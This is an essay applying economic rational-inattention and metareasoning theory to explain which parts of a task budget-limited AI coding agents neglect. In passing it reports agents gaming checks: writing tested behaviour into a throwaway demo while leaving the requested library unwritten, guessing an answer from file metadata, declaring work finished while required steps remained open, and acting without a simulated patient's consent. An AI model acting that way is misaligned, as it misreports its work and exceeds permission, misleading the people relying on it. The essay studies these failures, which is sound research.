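# Rational inattention and where AI agents with limited reasoning budgets cut corners

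## Reasoning budgets and what it means to cut a corner

A language model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps, reading files, running commands and using the results to choose the next step. Each step uses computation, money and time, so agents nearly always work under some limit. They also often submit incomplete work. One possible explanation for which parts are missing is rational inattention, a theory from economics in which decision makers ignore whatever isn't worth the attention it would take. Economists developed the theory to explain human choices, and it is an open question whether it fits language models or whether something simpler explains the gaps.

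Suppose the maintainer of an open-source library asks a coding agent to write a new function. The agent can run the repository's tests while its budget lasts. The instructions also ask it to handle edge cases (unusual inputs such as an empty string), write documentation and follow the project's style guide, none of which the tests check. The budget is ample for any one of these jobs but probably too small to do them all carefully. The agent writes the function, runs the tests, sees that they pass and submits. The documentation is a single vague line, the function crashes on an empty string, and the formatting is wrong. Passing the tests, handling edge cases, writing documentation and following the style guide are four task aspects, meaning parts or properties of a task that an agent can do well or badly independently of one another.

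Real agents have produced much the same result. In *Research Update* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, gave 18 issues from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests, which it could not see, in 38% of runs. METR then reviewed 15 submissions by hand and found none that a maintainer could merge as it stood. The four that had passed the maintainers' tests all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or substandard documentation, and three had formatting or typing problems. The sample is tiny and the model is now old. But for a larger study, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR had maintainers review patches that had passed the automatic grader of a standard coding benchmark, and the maintainers would not have merged many of them.

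### What limits an agent

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A model produces tokens one at a time, and each takes some computation, so developers set prices and limits by the token. Most current models write a reasoning trace, or working text, before the final answer. OpenAI tells developers to expect from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. Its users cannot read these tokens but pay for them as output. The computation a trained model uses while working on a task is called test-time compute.

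Models learn much of their skill at writing useful traces through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem repeatedly, a program checks the result (does the answer match, do the tests pass), and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Harnessing the Reasoning Economy* that this reward depends only on the final outcome, which leaves the model free to find its own way there. The reward also doesn't constrain anything else the program doesn't check. Developers can also penalize length by deducting an amount per token from the reward.

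An effort setting, usually running from low to max, lets a user ask the model to reason less or more. Anthropic's documentation page *Effort* calls it "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and it affects much more than the reasoning trace. Claude models make fewer tool calls at lower settings and may write fuller code comments at higher ones, which would count towards the documentation in the coding case. For its small model Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic warns that low effort in long agent prompts makes the model more likely to cut corners by skipping a search, skipping a check or stopping early.

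"Low" effort can mean different things on different models because developers build the control in different ways. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) lists several: OpenAI trained its open model gpt-oss to follow effort keywords, Qwen3 enforces a limit by interrupting the reasoning, and Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with a penalty for attempts that exceed a token budget set for each problem. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a stronger token penalty at lower effort levels, with no hard limit.

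Researchers also disagree on how the finished control behaves. Sun and colleagues describe it as a multiplier on computation. On terminal tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level, going from low to extra-high multiplied the mean cost by about two and a half. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that the length of traces on arithmetic was nearly the same across levels, and concluded that training had already settled most of the allocation. The models and tasks differ, so both descriptions may be right where they apply.

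A hard token cap, by contrast, ends the output at a fixed number of tokens, wherever the model is in its work. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, its cap applies to each request. An agent's run consists of many requests, so the cap does not limit the run as a whole. With OpenAI's version, a response can end before any visible text appears, and the user then pays for the reasoning but gets no answer. This failure is easy to recognise, and the model does not choose which part of the task to drop.

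An advisory budget falls between the two. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that adds a running countdown of tokens for the whole run to the model's input, but the model can exceed this budget. Anthropic warns that if the budget is plainly too small for the job, the model may decline the task, shrink it drastically or stop with a partial result.

Other budgets limit the number of actions. *R³-Bench* (2026) tests how models divide one budget among several problems. Agents can see how many tool actions they have left, and once they have none, the system permits only bookkeeping and final answers. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) call limits on an agent's own computation "internal budgets" and limits on its actions "external budgets". Here, "reasoning budget" covers both, along with limits on time.

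A limit matters only if it binds or if the agent responds to it. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) reports a case in which neither happened. An agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.77 search calls with a budget of 30 tool calls and 14.24 with a budget of 100, so the size of the budget was not why it stopped searching.

### Four things that look alike from outside

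The maintainer in the coding case sees only a submission with holes in it. At least four different events could have produced them.

An agent neglects an aspect of a task when it omits or skimps on that aspect despite being able to handle it on its own. Omissions are easy to find in logs of agents' work. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) reports 103 runs (15.3% of the total) in which the agent either had not read relevant source code or had knowingly left out something it was in a position to test. The finished tests could still pass. An omission in a log is not enough to establish neglect, because the log does not show how well the agent would have done the missing part.

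Stopping early means ending the whole run while both budget and work remain. The best figures come from *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026), in which 14 models acted as advocates for simulated patients, arranging equipment and appointments across insurers and clinics. Each run had a limit of 150 actions, and the agent could see how many remained. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 744 ended because the agent declared itself finished while required work was still open, and only 219 reached the limit. Nearly all of the agents that quit early had done some of the work. An early stop leaves out whatever the agent planned to do last, regardless of its value. If the coding agent had planned to write the documentation last, the documentation would be missing even if it was important.

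A shortcut is an attempt to pass a check with less effort, without doing the intended work. In *Terminal-World* (2026), an agent was asked to recover a piece of text from machine-tool instructions by working out the shapes that the tool would trace. Instead, it noticed a label in the file's metadata, searched for the word "emboss", and reported "Embossed text" as the answer, which failed the check. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents with access to the tests passed them by writing the tested behaviour into a throwaway demo, and left the library that the user had requested unused or unwritten. The coding agent would be taking the same kind of shortcut if its function simply returned the outputs that the visible tests expect.

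Breaking a rule is not always "cheaper", as that definition requires. Agents in the patient-advocacy study often reached the right outcome while breaking a rule, most often by acting without the patient's consent. Among runs that reached every required outcome, Vasudevan and colleagues found that the rule-breaking ones took 80 steps on average, compared with 56 for the valid ones. When the same model worked on the same case, the invalid run was shorter in only a third of pairs.

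The remaining case is inability. *A Logic of Inability* (2026) uses a locked door to illustrate the everyday difference between being unable to enter and merely being unwilling. One of METR's tasks asked for a function that splits a string by visible characters, where a single emoji may consist of several code units. An agent that doesn't understand how such characters are built will get the edge cases wrong, however large its reasoning budget.

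### Telling neglect from inability

A missing edge case looks the same in a submission whether the agent could not handle it or never tried. Telling these apart requires testing the same model on that aspect of the task alone. *p*(alone) is the probability that the model does the aspect well by itself, and *p*(joint) is the probability that it does the aspect well within the full task. If both are low, the model lacks the ability. If *p*(alone) is high and *p*(joint) is low, the model can do the work but doesn't do it in the full task, and the difference measures how much performance is lost there.

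The comparison is meaningful only if the model and effort setting stay the same and the budget for the aspect alone is no larger than the budget for the full task. Documentation is simple to test this way, by giving the agent a finished function and asking it to write the documentation. METR's reviewers suspected that many of the lapses they saw would be easy to fix once someone told the agent about them, which is a guess that *p*(alone) is high.

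*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to running this comparison for edge cases. The study collected 212 pairs of changes from 35 open-source projects. In each pair, the first change completed its task but introduced a defect, which the second change repaired. The researchers gave agents only the first task, then ran the tests for both changes. Across eleven models, agents completed the original task in 60.7% of cases, but completed it and avoided the defect in only 14.8%. When the researchers described the defect to five of the models, those models fixed it 91.2% of the time. Unprompted, the same five had completed the original task and avoided the defect 19.9% of the time. Some of the repairs were trivial. In one case, the task required reordering two operations, which made the program read a one-time stream of values twice. All eleven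 models missed this defect, which a one-line change fixes.

Neglect explains only part of this large gap. The 19.9% figure also counts runs that failed the original task for unrelated reasons. On the tests for the later defect alone, the five models passed an average of 27.6%. More seriously, describing the defect does the hard part for the agent, which is finding it, so the result shows that the models can repair the defect but leaves open whether they could have spotted it.

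In a second experiment, Patel and colleagues added a request to consider edge cases that the task did not mention, without naming any. The share of full successes rose from 18.4% to 31.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 24.5% to 32.6% for Claude Opus 5, so these two models had been missing some defects they were able to find. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 17.0% to 13.7%, and all three models completed the original task less often. The rest of the gap could come from neglect or inability. A cleaner test would give the agent the finished code and ask only which inputs break it.

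The same caution applies to the patient-advocacy study. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a verified sequence of steps, the share of runs that passed every check rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other. The models could clearly carry out a plan, but they may not have been able to find it themselves.

### Two meanings of attention, and four explanations

Attention in the economist's sense is easily confused with attention in transformers, the type of neural network used in language models, where it is the central operation. For each token, the network computes numerical weights over the tokens before it and takes a weighted average of the vectors that represent them. The weights add up to one, like shares of a budget, but a small weight saves no computation because a standard transformer performs the same arithmetic whatever the weight. In the economist's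 sense, attention is scarce because studying one thing means giving up something else. An agent faces this scarcity when it chooses which file to open or which problem to reason about next.

There are four competing explanations for the neglect that remains after ruling out early stops, shortcuts and inability. According to rational inattention, the agent neglects an aspect of the task when learning about it would take more effort than the knowledge is worth. On the costly-computation view, the agent already has the information it needs but saves effort by not fully thinking it through. On the trained-habits view, the agent repeats routines it learned in training, regardless of the current task's stakes or budget. On the unrewarded-work view, the agent skips an aspect because the checks used in training never rewarded it.

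## Rational inattention and the parts of a task it says will be ignored

Christopher Sims, an economist at Princeton, developed rational inattention to explain why prices and spending react slowly to news that anyone can look up. In *Implications of rational inattention*, Sims (2003) assumed that people receive such news through a channel of limited capacity, so their actions can reflect only part of it. Similarly, a coding agent can find the style guide, the existing documentation and the code that will call the new function in the repository, but reading them uses up tokens and tool calls.

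In most earlier economic models of people acting on incomplete information, the modeller decides what each person can see. Rational inattention models instead let people choose to look at anything, in any amount of detail. *Rational Inattention*, a review of the field by Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), gives the example of a manager who sets a price without knowing the state of the market. The manager can study periods of low demand closely and price accurately in them, while guessing the rest of the time, and so chooses which mistakes to risk.

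### The problem the agent solves

Let *x*, the state, stand for the facts that the agent doesn't know and that affect what it should do. The agent starts with prior beliefs about *x*, takes an action *a*, and receives utility *u*(*a*, *x*). What it chooses is *P*(*a* | *x*), the probability of taking each action in each state. An agent that learns nothing acts the same way in every state, whereas a well-informed agent's action varies with *x*. The agent chooses these probabilities to maximise

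E[*u*(*a*, *x*)] − λ · *I*(*a*; *x*)

The first term is expected utility. In the second, *I*(*a*; *x*) is the mutual information between action and state, and λ, the information cost, is the utility given up per unit of information.

Mutual information depends on entropy, a measure of uncertainty that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. The entropy of a state *x* with probabilities *p*(*x*) is −Σ *p*(*x*) log *p*(*x*). The unit is the bit if the logarithm is base 2 and the nat, about 1.44 bits, if it is natural. A fair coin has one bit of entropy. The mutual information between the state and the action is the average amount by which knowing the action reduces the entropy of the state.

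Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, proved that if an agent attends optimally, we can measure what it has learned by looking at what it does. If two findings would lead to the same action, telling them apart uses attention for no benefit, so the agent is better off not separating them. A coding agent that only needs to know whether its function will ever receive an empty string gains nothing from learning which of six callers sends it.

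Using mutual information to measure the cost of information also has a practical interpretation. Matějka and McKay point out that if an agent learns by asking yes-or-no questions it designs itself, each taking the same effort, the entropy-based cost is proportional to the expected number of questions. Reading files and running searches is similar, although an agent can't use a repository to answer every question it might want to ask.

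### The choice rule

To find the best probabilities, consider making action *a* slightly more likely in state *x*. The agent gains *u*(*a*, *x*) per unit of added probability. It also pays for tying its action more closely to the state, and this marginal cost works out as λ · log[*P*(*a* | *x*) / *P*(*a*)], where *P*(*a*) is the overall probability of the action, averaged across states. At the optimum the difference between gain and cost must be equal for all the actions the agent uses in that state. Otherwise it could do better by shifting probability from one to another. Setting the differences equal and rearranging gives

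*P*(*a* | *x*) = *P*(*a*) · exp(*u*(*a*, *x*)/λ) / Σ_b *P*(*b*) · exp(*u*(*b*, *x*)/λ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all available actions *b* and makes the probabilities add up to one. An action is more likely when it has a higher payoff in the actual state, and when it has a higher *P*(*a*), which reflects how promising the action looked beforehand. As λ approaches zero, the agent always picks the best action, and when λ is very large, it ignores the state and follows its prior beliefs. Because payoffs appear only as *u*/λ, doubling every payoff has the same effect as halving the information cost.

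The simplest case has two options that look equally good in advance. One is correct, and choosing it is worth *r* more than choosing the other. The rule then gives

probability of a correct choice = e^(*r*/λ) / (1 + e^(*r*/λ))

When *r* equals λ, the agent is right 73% of the time. Accuracy rises to 88% when *r* is twice λ and to 98% when it is four times λ. It stays below 100% whenever λ is above zero, because the effort of removing the last errors would outweigh the reward for removing them.

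### Why some options are never chosen

The rule leaves *P*(*a*) to be worked out, and for some actions the answer is zero. The agent then never takes the action, even in states where it would be best. Engh (2026), in *A Comment on Rational Inattention with Arbitrary Choice Sets*, restates the condition that determines which actions these are. For each action, average the following ratio over the agent's prior beliefs about *x*:

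exp(*u*(*a*, *x*)/λ) / Σ_b *P*(*b*) · exp(*u*(*b*, *x*)/λ)

The average must equal one for every action the agent uses and can't exceed one for any action it never uses. Engh interprets this to mean that giving a little probability to an unused action would bring no marginal benefit, even after the agent had adjusted its attention to make the best of it.

For example, suppose a coding agent is deciding whether to add a special branch for empty strings. The right decision is worth 2λ more than the wrong one, so exp(*r*/λ) is about 7.39, and the agent is 90% confident that the branch is unnecessary. If it never writes the branch, the average for "write the branch" is 0.9/7.39 + 0.1 × 7.39, or about 0.86. Because this is below one, the agent leaves the branch out without investigating. At 80% confidence the average is about 1.59, so the agent investigates.

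The agent stops investigating and guesses once its prior confidence exceeds 88%, the accuracy given by the two-option formula. An agent that investigates ends up right 88% of the time, whatever its prior was, so it has no reason to look if it expects to be right more often by guessing. An agent that is 90% sure the empty string needs no handling will therefore skip the check, and the function will fail in the one case in ten where handling is needed.

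Matějka and McKay illustrate the same effect with a traveller choosing between a train of known speed and two buses, each equally likely to be fast or slow. All three options have the same expected payoff. If the buses' speeds are strongly negatively correlated, one of them is probably fast, so the traveller tries to find out which one and stops considering the train. This can happen even when both buses might be slow and the train might be best.

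*Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets, and Stochastic Choice* (Caplin, Dean and Leahy, 2019) showed that the theory generally implies such narrowing, with the agent considering only a subset of the alternatives. *Discrete Actions in Information-Constrained Decision Problems* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2019) found that even when actions lie on a continuous scale, agents with limited capacity often settle on a few separate values, as a shop might alternate between a regular price and a sale price.

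Adding a new option can also lead an agent to choose one it had ignored. In another of Matějka and McKay's examples, an agent always takes a safe payoff of one half and never a gamble that pays one in an unlikely state and nothing otherwise. The researchers then add a third option with a large gain in one state and a large loss in the other. This option makes it worth finding out which state holds, and once the agent has that information, it sometimes takes the original gamble. In a coding task, a new requirement could similarly lead an agent to read a file and notice an edge case it would otherwise have missed.

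### From options to task aspects

An aspect of a task is usually a matter of degree, such as how much detail the documentation should contain. Suppose each aspect has a correct setting *x* that the agent doesn't know, and the agent's prior beliefs about *x* follow a normal distribution with variance σ². The agent chooses a setting *y* and loses *w*(*x* − *y*)², where the weight *w* measures how much errors on that aspect matter. The aspects are independent, so learning about one gives no information about another.

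The best the agent can do is set *y* to its best estimate of *x*. Its expected loss is then *wv*, where *v* is the variance that remains after it has studied the aspect. Reducing the variance from σ² to *v* takes ½ ln(σ²/*v*) nats of information. The agent therefore chooses *v* to minimise

*wv* + (λ/2) · ln(σ²/*v*)

Setting the derivative, *w* − λ/(2*v*), to zero gives *v* = λ/(2*w*). Studying an aspect cannot leave the agent more uncertain than it was at the start, so

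remaining variance = the smaller of σ² and λ/(2*w*)

The agent ignores the aspect, learning nothing about it, if λ/(2*w*) is at least σ², or equivalently if 2*w*σ² ≤ λ, with λ measured per nat.

The threshold arises because even the first unit of information has limited value. When the remaining variance is *v*, a small amount of extra information reduces the expected loss at a rate of 2*wv* per nat. This rate starts at 2*w*σ² and falls as the agent learns. If the starting rate does not exceed λ, the agent ignores that aspect of the task. Otherwise it keeps learning until the rate falls to λ, which leaves every studied aspect with the same expected loss, λ/2.

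This example returns to the coding task, with σ² = 1 for all four aspects and invented weights of 8 for passing the tests, 4 for edge cases, 1 for documentation and 0.5 for the style guide. The table shows how many bits of information the agent acquires about each aspect.

| λ (per nat) | Tests | Edge cases | Documentation | Style guide | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
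| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 6 |

At λ = 4, for instance, the remaining variance for the tests is 4/(2 × 8) = 0.25, a quarter of the original, and reducing it that far takes one bit. For documentation the formula gives 4/(2 × 1) = 2, which is above the original variance of 1, so the agent acquires no information about it.

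The table also describes an agent with a fixed information budget, for which λ is a shadow price, meaning the value of one more unit of the budget. λ falls as the budget grows. With a budget of 1.5 bits, the agent behaves as if λ were 4. It begins to learn about documentation only when its budget exceeds 2.5 bits, and about the style guide only above 4 bits. As the budget increases, the agent starts attending to new aspects in descending order of *w*σ² and never reduces its attention to the others.

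An agent that learns zero bits about an aspect of a task may still produce something for it. The agent sets *y* to the average of its prior beliefs, so it does the same thing whatever the task requires. For documentation, this might be a vague line that would suit almost any function, like the one in the coding example's submission.

### A fixed price or a fixed budget

Sims gave agents a fixed limit on how much information they can process, while most later work subtracts a penalty from their payoff for each unit they process. The two approaches are interchangeable within a single problem, as the table illustrates, but Matějka and McKay note that they diverge when the problem changes.

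Suppose the weight on documentation rises from 1 to 4. If attention has a constant price of 4, the agent learns half a bit about documentation and as much as before about everything else. If the agent instead has a fixed budget of 1.5 bits, it can learn about documentation only by learning less about the other parts. Documentation gets 0.33 bits, while tests fall from 1 bit to 0.83 and edge cases from 0.5 to 0.33. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe a financial model that relies on this kind of competition for attention. Trouble in one market draws investors' attention away from a healthy one, where uncertainty then rises and prices drop.

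With a fixed budget of 1.5 bits, an agent asked only for documentation spends the whole budget on it. In the full task, the agent spends none of the budget on documentation, so its performance on that aspect drops. With a constant price of 4, the agent learns nothing about documentation in either case, so there is no gap between *p*(alone) and *p*(joint). A gap would appear only if the stakes or the costs changed when documentation became the whole task. They may well change, since a request for documentation alone makes clear that somebody wants it.

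A token limit on an agent's whole run is closer to a fixed budget. An effort setting might act more like a penalty on each token, since the agent could use more but has learned to be sparing. Both may apply at once.

### Aspects that cost different amounts to study

The standard model assumes that every bit of information is equally hard to acquire, whatever it is about. Kőszegi and Matějka (2020), in *Choice Simplification*, consider this an advantage when the aim is to study how the benefits of information direct attention. The assumption is unrealistic for a coding agent, which may find the documentation conventions in a file it has already opened but may have to write and run experiments to find the inputs that crash a function.

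The Gaussian result extends to the case where each independent aspect has its own information cost, λᵢ per nat. The agent ignores aspect *i* when 2*w*ᵢσᵢ² ≤ λᵢ, so its choice depends on the benefit of information relative to its cost. Suppose λ is 8 for edge cases and 1 for documentation. With the weights in the table, edge cases matter four times as much as documentation, but the agent acquires half a bit about documentation and nothing about edge cases, so a maintainer might conclude that it had its priorities backwards.

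Sometimes even separate prices are too simple, because the agent can't get information in whatever form it likes. Maćkowiak and colleagues use Sims's example of an oil prospector, who has to drill a test well and can't pay a tenth of the price for a rough idea of what is underground. They also describe experiments in which people judged which of two colours of ball was more common on a screen. Telling 49 balls from 51 was much harder than telling 10 from 90, but the two tasks are equally difficult as measured by mutual information when only two outcomes are possible. Like the test well, an agent's test run uses roughly the same amount of its budget whether the agent wants a hint or a definite answer, which favours either running the full test or skipping it.

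Economists have therefore tried other cost functions. *Rationally Inattentive Behavior* (Caplin, Dean and Leahy, 2017) generalised the entropy cost so that some things can be harder to learn than others and people can respond only weakly to incentives. Two tests of the theory, NIAS and NIAC, do not assume a particular cost function.

This flexibility lets a researcher fit the theory to whatever the agent left out, by deciding after seeing the results how much effort each aspect is assumed to require. With language model agents, a researcher can partly avoid this problem by counting the tokens and tool calls an agent needs to investigate each aspect separately, then using those counts to set the relative effort values before running the full task.

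### Related aspects

The ranking by *w*σ² also assumes that aspects are unrelated. Kőszegi and Matějka study related aspects, starting with a shopper who buys two goods and doesn't know how much they will enjoy each. The shopper can learn only one thing: their taste for the first good, their taste for the second, the difference between the two, or the sum.

When the goods are substitutes, such as cinema and theatre tickets, the difference is most useful to know because it shows which good to buy more of. The shopper learns the difference, ignores the total and spends a fixed amount on the pair. For complements the total matters more, so the shopper decides how much to buy overall and splits the purchase evenly, without considering which good is better. A number θ between −1 and 1 measures how substitutable the goods are. The harm from uncertainty is proportional to 1/(1 − θ) for the difference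 and 1/(1 + θ) for the total. At θ = 0.5, uncertainty about the difference does three times as much harm as uncertainty about the total.

Kőszegi and Matějka suggest that people budget their time in the same way when tasks are substitutes, such as different ways to study for an exam. An agent with two ways of testing a function might likewise think carefully about which to use without considering whether the function needs more testing than usual.

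In their general model, the agent splits its uncertainty into independent combinations of the unknowns, such as the difference and the total. The same formula as before applies to each combination and leaves a variance equal to the smaller of σ² and λ/(2Λ), where Λ is the weight on errors in that combination. As information gets easier to acquire, the agent learns about more combinations, in order of importance. There is still a threshold, but the agent may ignore a comparison or an overall level while still learning something about every aspect.

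Correlated uncertainty has a similar effect. Suppose documentation and style both have weight 1 and variance 1, and λ is 2. If the two are independent, each is exactly at the threshold and the agent ignores both. If their correct settings have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because strict maintainers are strict about everything, learning about what they have in common improves both. Rescaled to keep a weight of 1, this common part has a variance of 1.8. The agent acquires about 0.4 bits of information about it and none about how the two aspects differ. It would adjust its documentation and formatting together, depending on how strict the project seemed.

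Few real tasks divide this neatly. *Multivariate Rational Inattention* (Miao, Wu and Young, 2022) provides a numerical method for finding the best allocation of attention when many variables interact and change over time.

### A version without noise

Xavier Gabaix, an economist at Harvard, developed a related model called sparsity. *Behavioral Inattention* (Gabaix, 2017) describes a version in which a person starts with a default belief about each variable and adjusts it towards the truth. The size of the adjustment depends on an attention parameter *m*, which ranges from 0 (the person keeps the default) to 1 (the person takes full account of the true value). Rational inattention produces random errors, whereas a person in Gabaix's model always acts the same way given the same facts.

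Let *s* measure the importance of a variable, combining its variance with its effect on the best action. The person chooses *m* to minimise

½(1 − *m*)²*s* + κ*m*^α

where κ is the cost of thinking and α determines the shape of that cost. Whether anything gets zero attention depends on α:

- With α = 0 there is a fixed cost for considering a variable at all. The person gives it full attention if *s* is at least 2κ, and otherwise none.
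- With α = 1 the cost is linear, and *m* is the larger of 0 and 1 − κ/*s*. Attention is zero up to a threshold and then rises smoothly.
- With α = 2 the cost is quadratic, and *m* = *s*/(2κ + *s*). Every variable that matters at all gets some attention.

The linear case matches the Gaussian result from rational inattention. In the coding example *s* equals 2*w*, and if κ and λ are both 4, attention to the four aspects is 0.75, 0.5, 0 and 0. The agent in the table reduces its variance by the same proportions when λ is 4. A quadratic cost would instead give about 0.67, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.11, so the agent would skimp on documentation and style but not ignore them. Complete neglect therefore results from the cost assigned to the first small amount of attention. If an agent did a little of everything, that would be evidence against some cost functions, but it would not show that the agent allocates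 its effort badly.

Gabaix also collected ten estimates of *m* from studies of people. The average was 0.44, and attention was generally higher for larger parts of the total value. Car buyers took account of 76% of future petrol costs, which were worth 58% of the price of the car. Shoppers in one study responded to a sales tax of about 7% as if it were about 2.5%, or 35% of its actual size. Bidders for iPods on eBay ignored shipping costs equal to 3% of the price.

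The pattern fits the theory, but importance isn't the only thing that affects attention. Investors responded less to company earnings announced on Fridays than to earnings announced on other days, with estimates of 0.41 and 0.54, although the news was equally important. Buyers of used cars paid more attention to the later digits of the mileage than investors paid to earnings, even though those digits mattered less. Comparisons between such different settings are rough, since the effort needed to pay attention probably differed too.

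The closest parallel to ignoring parts of a task may be research on consumers who ignore some features of a product. *Discrete choice in marketing through the lens of rational inattention* (2023) derives this behaviour from an optimal use of limited attention, so the features a buyer ignores can change with the set of products on offer. A simpler model might assume that the buyer never cares about those features.

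### What the agent has to know beforehand

In the Gaussian model, an agent can decide whether an aspect is worth studying before it studies it, because the decision depends only on *w*, σ² and λ. For example, an agent can know that documentation errors are rarely serious without knowing what this function's documentation should contain.

It must still acquire that knowledge. Maćkowiak and colleagues regard the theory as an "as-if" model, which describes the behaviour people learn through experience and doesn't assume that they solve the equations. They expect it to work best for repeated decisions with plenty of available information. A recruiter who reads hundreds of CVs a day learns where to look, but a driver who sees the car in front burst a tyre and spin has no such practice and probably won't look in the best place.

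A model that has attempted many coding tasks in training resembles the recruiter. But the theory requires attention to adjust when the stakes of a particular task change, and the model's attention won't do that if it learned a fixed routine.

The agent's beliefs can also be wrong. σ² is the agent's own uncertainty, so an agent that is wrongly confident about edge cases will ignore them, as in the example of the empty string. Maćkowiak and colleagues note that mistaken beliefs can do more harm in this theory than in others because they also determine where the agent looks. An overconfident agent may never see the evidence that would correct it.

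Kőszegi and Matějka add that their information cost could also represent the cost of calculation, for someone who has the facts but hasn't worked out what they imply. An agent might read the whole style guide but not check its code against each rule. The same threshold could then describe an agent that limits how much it thinks, which makes rational inattention hard to distinguish from costly computation from finished work alone.

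### Predictions

To test the theory, a researcher has to fix the stakes, the agent's uncertainty and the costs before looking at what the agent left out. Given those, it makes the following predictions:

1. Raising the stakes of an aspect that the agent already studies makes its work on that aspect more accurate. If the agent pays a constant price for information, multiplying all the stakes by the same factor also increases its total effort. If it has a fixed budget that it already uses up, this changes nothing.
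2. Slightly raising the stakes of an ignored aspect has no effect until 2*w*σ² exceeds λ. At λ = 4 in the coding example, the weight on documentation would have to more than double.
3. The agent pays more attention to aspects it is more uncertain about. Assuring it that inputs are never empty should make it stop checking for empty inputs, even if the assurance is false.
4. Making an aspect cheaper to investigate, for instance by telling the agent which page of the style guide applies, increases attention to that aspect and can end its neglect.
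5. As the budget grows, the agent takes up aspects in order of *w*σ², adjusted for any differences in cost. It never pays less attention to an aspect because it has more to spend.
6. Under a fixed budget, raising the stakes of one aspect takes attention away from the others that the agent is studying. At a constant price, unrelated aspects are unaffected.
7. When the agent ignores an aspect, its work on it is generic and doesn't vary with what the particular task requires.
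8. An unimportant aspect can escape neglect if learning about it also helps with a more important one.

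## Scarce computation instead of scarce information

Rational inattention concerns agents that lack information, but a language model answering a single question often lacks none, because the whole question is in its input. If a user asks a model to multiply 48,317 by 9,264, the two numbers determine the product. The product therefore has zero entropy given the prompt, and there is no information about it left to acquire. The model can still get it wrong, because multiplying takes computation. According to this objection, computation is the scarce resource, and a theory that treats only information as scarce models the wrong constraint.

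An agent working in a repository can be short of information, because it never opened the style guide, or short of computation, because it read the guide without applying it. A researcher could tell these apart by pasting the guide into the prompt, which should end the neglect if missing information caused it. If the neglect continues, the researcher can also list the rules that the code breaks, so that the agent doesn't have to check for them itself. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) cites work by Zhu and Griffiths showing that limited computation can stop an agent from making full use of evidence it already has.

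One could keep the older theory and let λ stand for the effort of thinking, as Kőszegi and Matějka suggest, but a single λ doesn't account for some problems being harder than others. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) criticise a standard rule for imperfect choice, in which better actions are exponentially more likely, because it depends on what an action is worth and ignores how hard that is to work out. Their example is an agent in a maze that prefers an orange star to a blue one. It heads for the orange star when the route there is easy to find, but settles for the blue one when finding that route takes a harder search, even though the best route is no longer. The rational inattention rule has the same exponential form, so it needs a different λ for each maze to reproduce this behaviour, and the theory gives no way to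 choose it.

Jacob and colleagues instead model the search itself and estimate how many steps each agent looks ahead. In simulated mazes, their model predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for the standard rule. The test favoured their model because the simulated agents searched exactly as it assumes, but the result does show that random noise is a poor model of a search that stops too soon.

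### The value of a computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out when thinking is worth its cost in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). Let *b* be an agent's current beliefs and *b′* its beliefs after carrying out a computation *c*. The value of the computation is

VOC(*c*) = E[max_a E[*U*(*a*) | *b′*]] − max_a E[*U*(*a*) | *b*] − cost(*c*)

The first term is the expected payoff of the action that will look best after the computation, and the second is the payoff of the action that looks best now. The agent runs the computation with the highest value. When no computation has a positive value, it stops thinking and acts.

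This time, the coding agent in the empty-string example has read all the relevant code and is 70% confident that the special branch is unnecessary. The right decision about the branch is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, so acting now has an expected value of 0.7. Tracing the code line by line would settle the question and raise the expected value to 1, a gain of 0.3. If tracing uses computation worth 0.1, the net gain is 0.2, so the agent does it. At 95% confidence, tracing would gain only 0.05, which is less than the computation is worth, so the agent submits without it and is wrong one time in twenty.

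A computation that cannot change the action has no benefit, however much it changes the agent's beliefs. Suppose a quick check would move the agent's confidence from 70% to either 90% or 60%. The agent leaves the branch out in both cases, so the check is useless on its own. But from 60%, another check might lower the confidence to 40% and reverse the decision. An agent that looks only one step ahead would never run the first check, although the two together might be worthwhile. *Learning to select computations* (2017) addresses this by treating the whole episode of thinking as a planning problem. Each computation carries a penalty, and the agent receives the expected reward of its best action when it stops.

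### Resource rationality

Psychologists have applied the same idea to people. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose that a mind uses whichever strategy gives the highest expected utility after subtracting the value of the time and mental resources it takes up. That value is whatever those resources could have achieved elsewhere. They contrast this with older economic models of search, which counted the time spent visiting shops to compare prices but not the effort of comparing the products. They treat rational inattention as one case within their framework, alongside models of noisy evidence and limited time.

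Like Maćkowiak and colleagues, they don't assume that people solve the optimisation problem when they face a decision. They think evolution, development and learning have mostly solved it already. For a language model, training would have to do this. So if a model's reasoning trace doesn't show it weighing whether more computation is worthwhile, that is not evidence against resource rationality.

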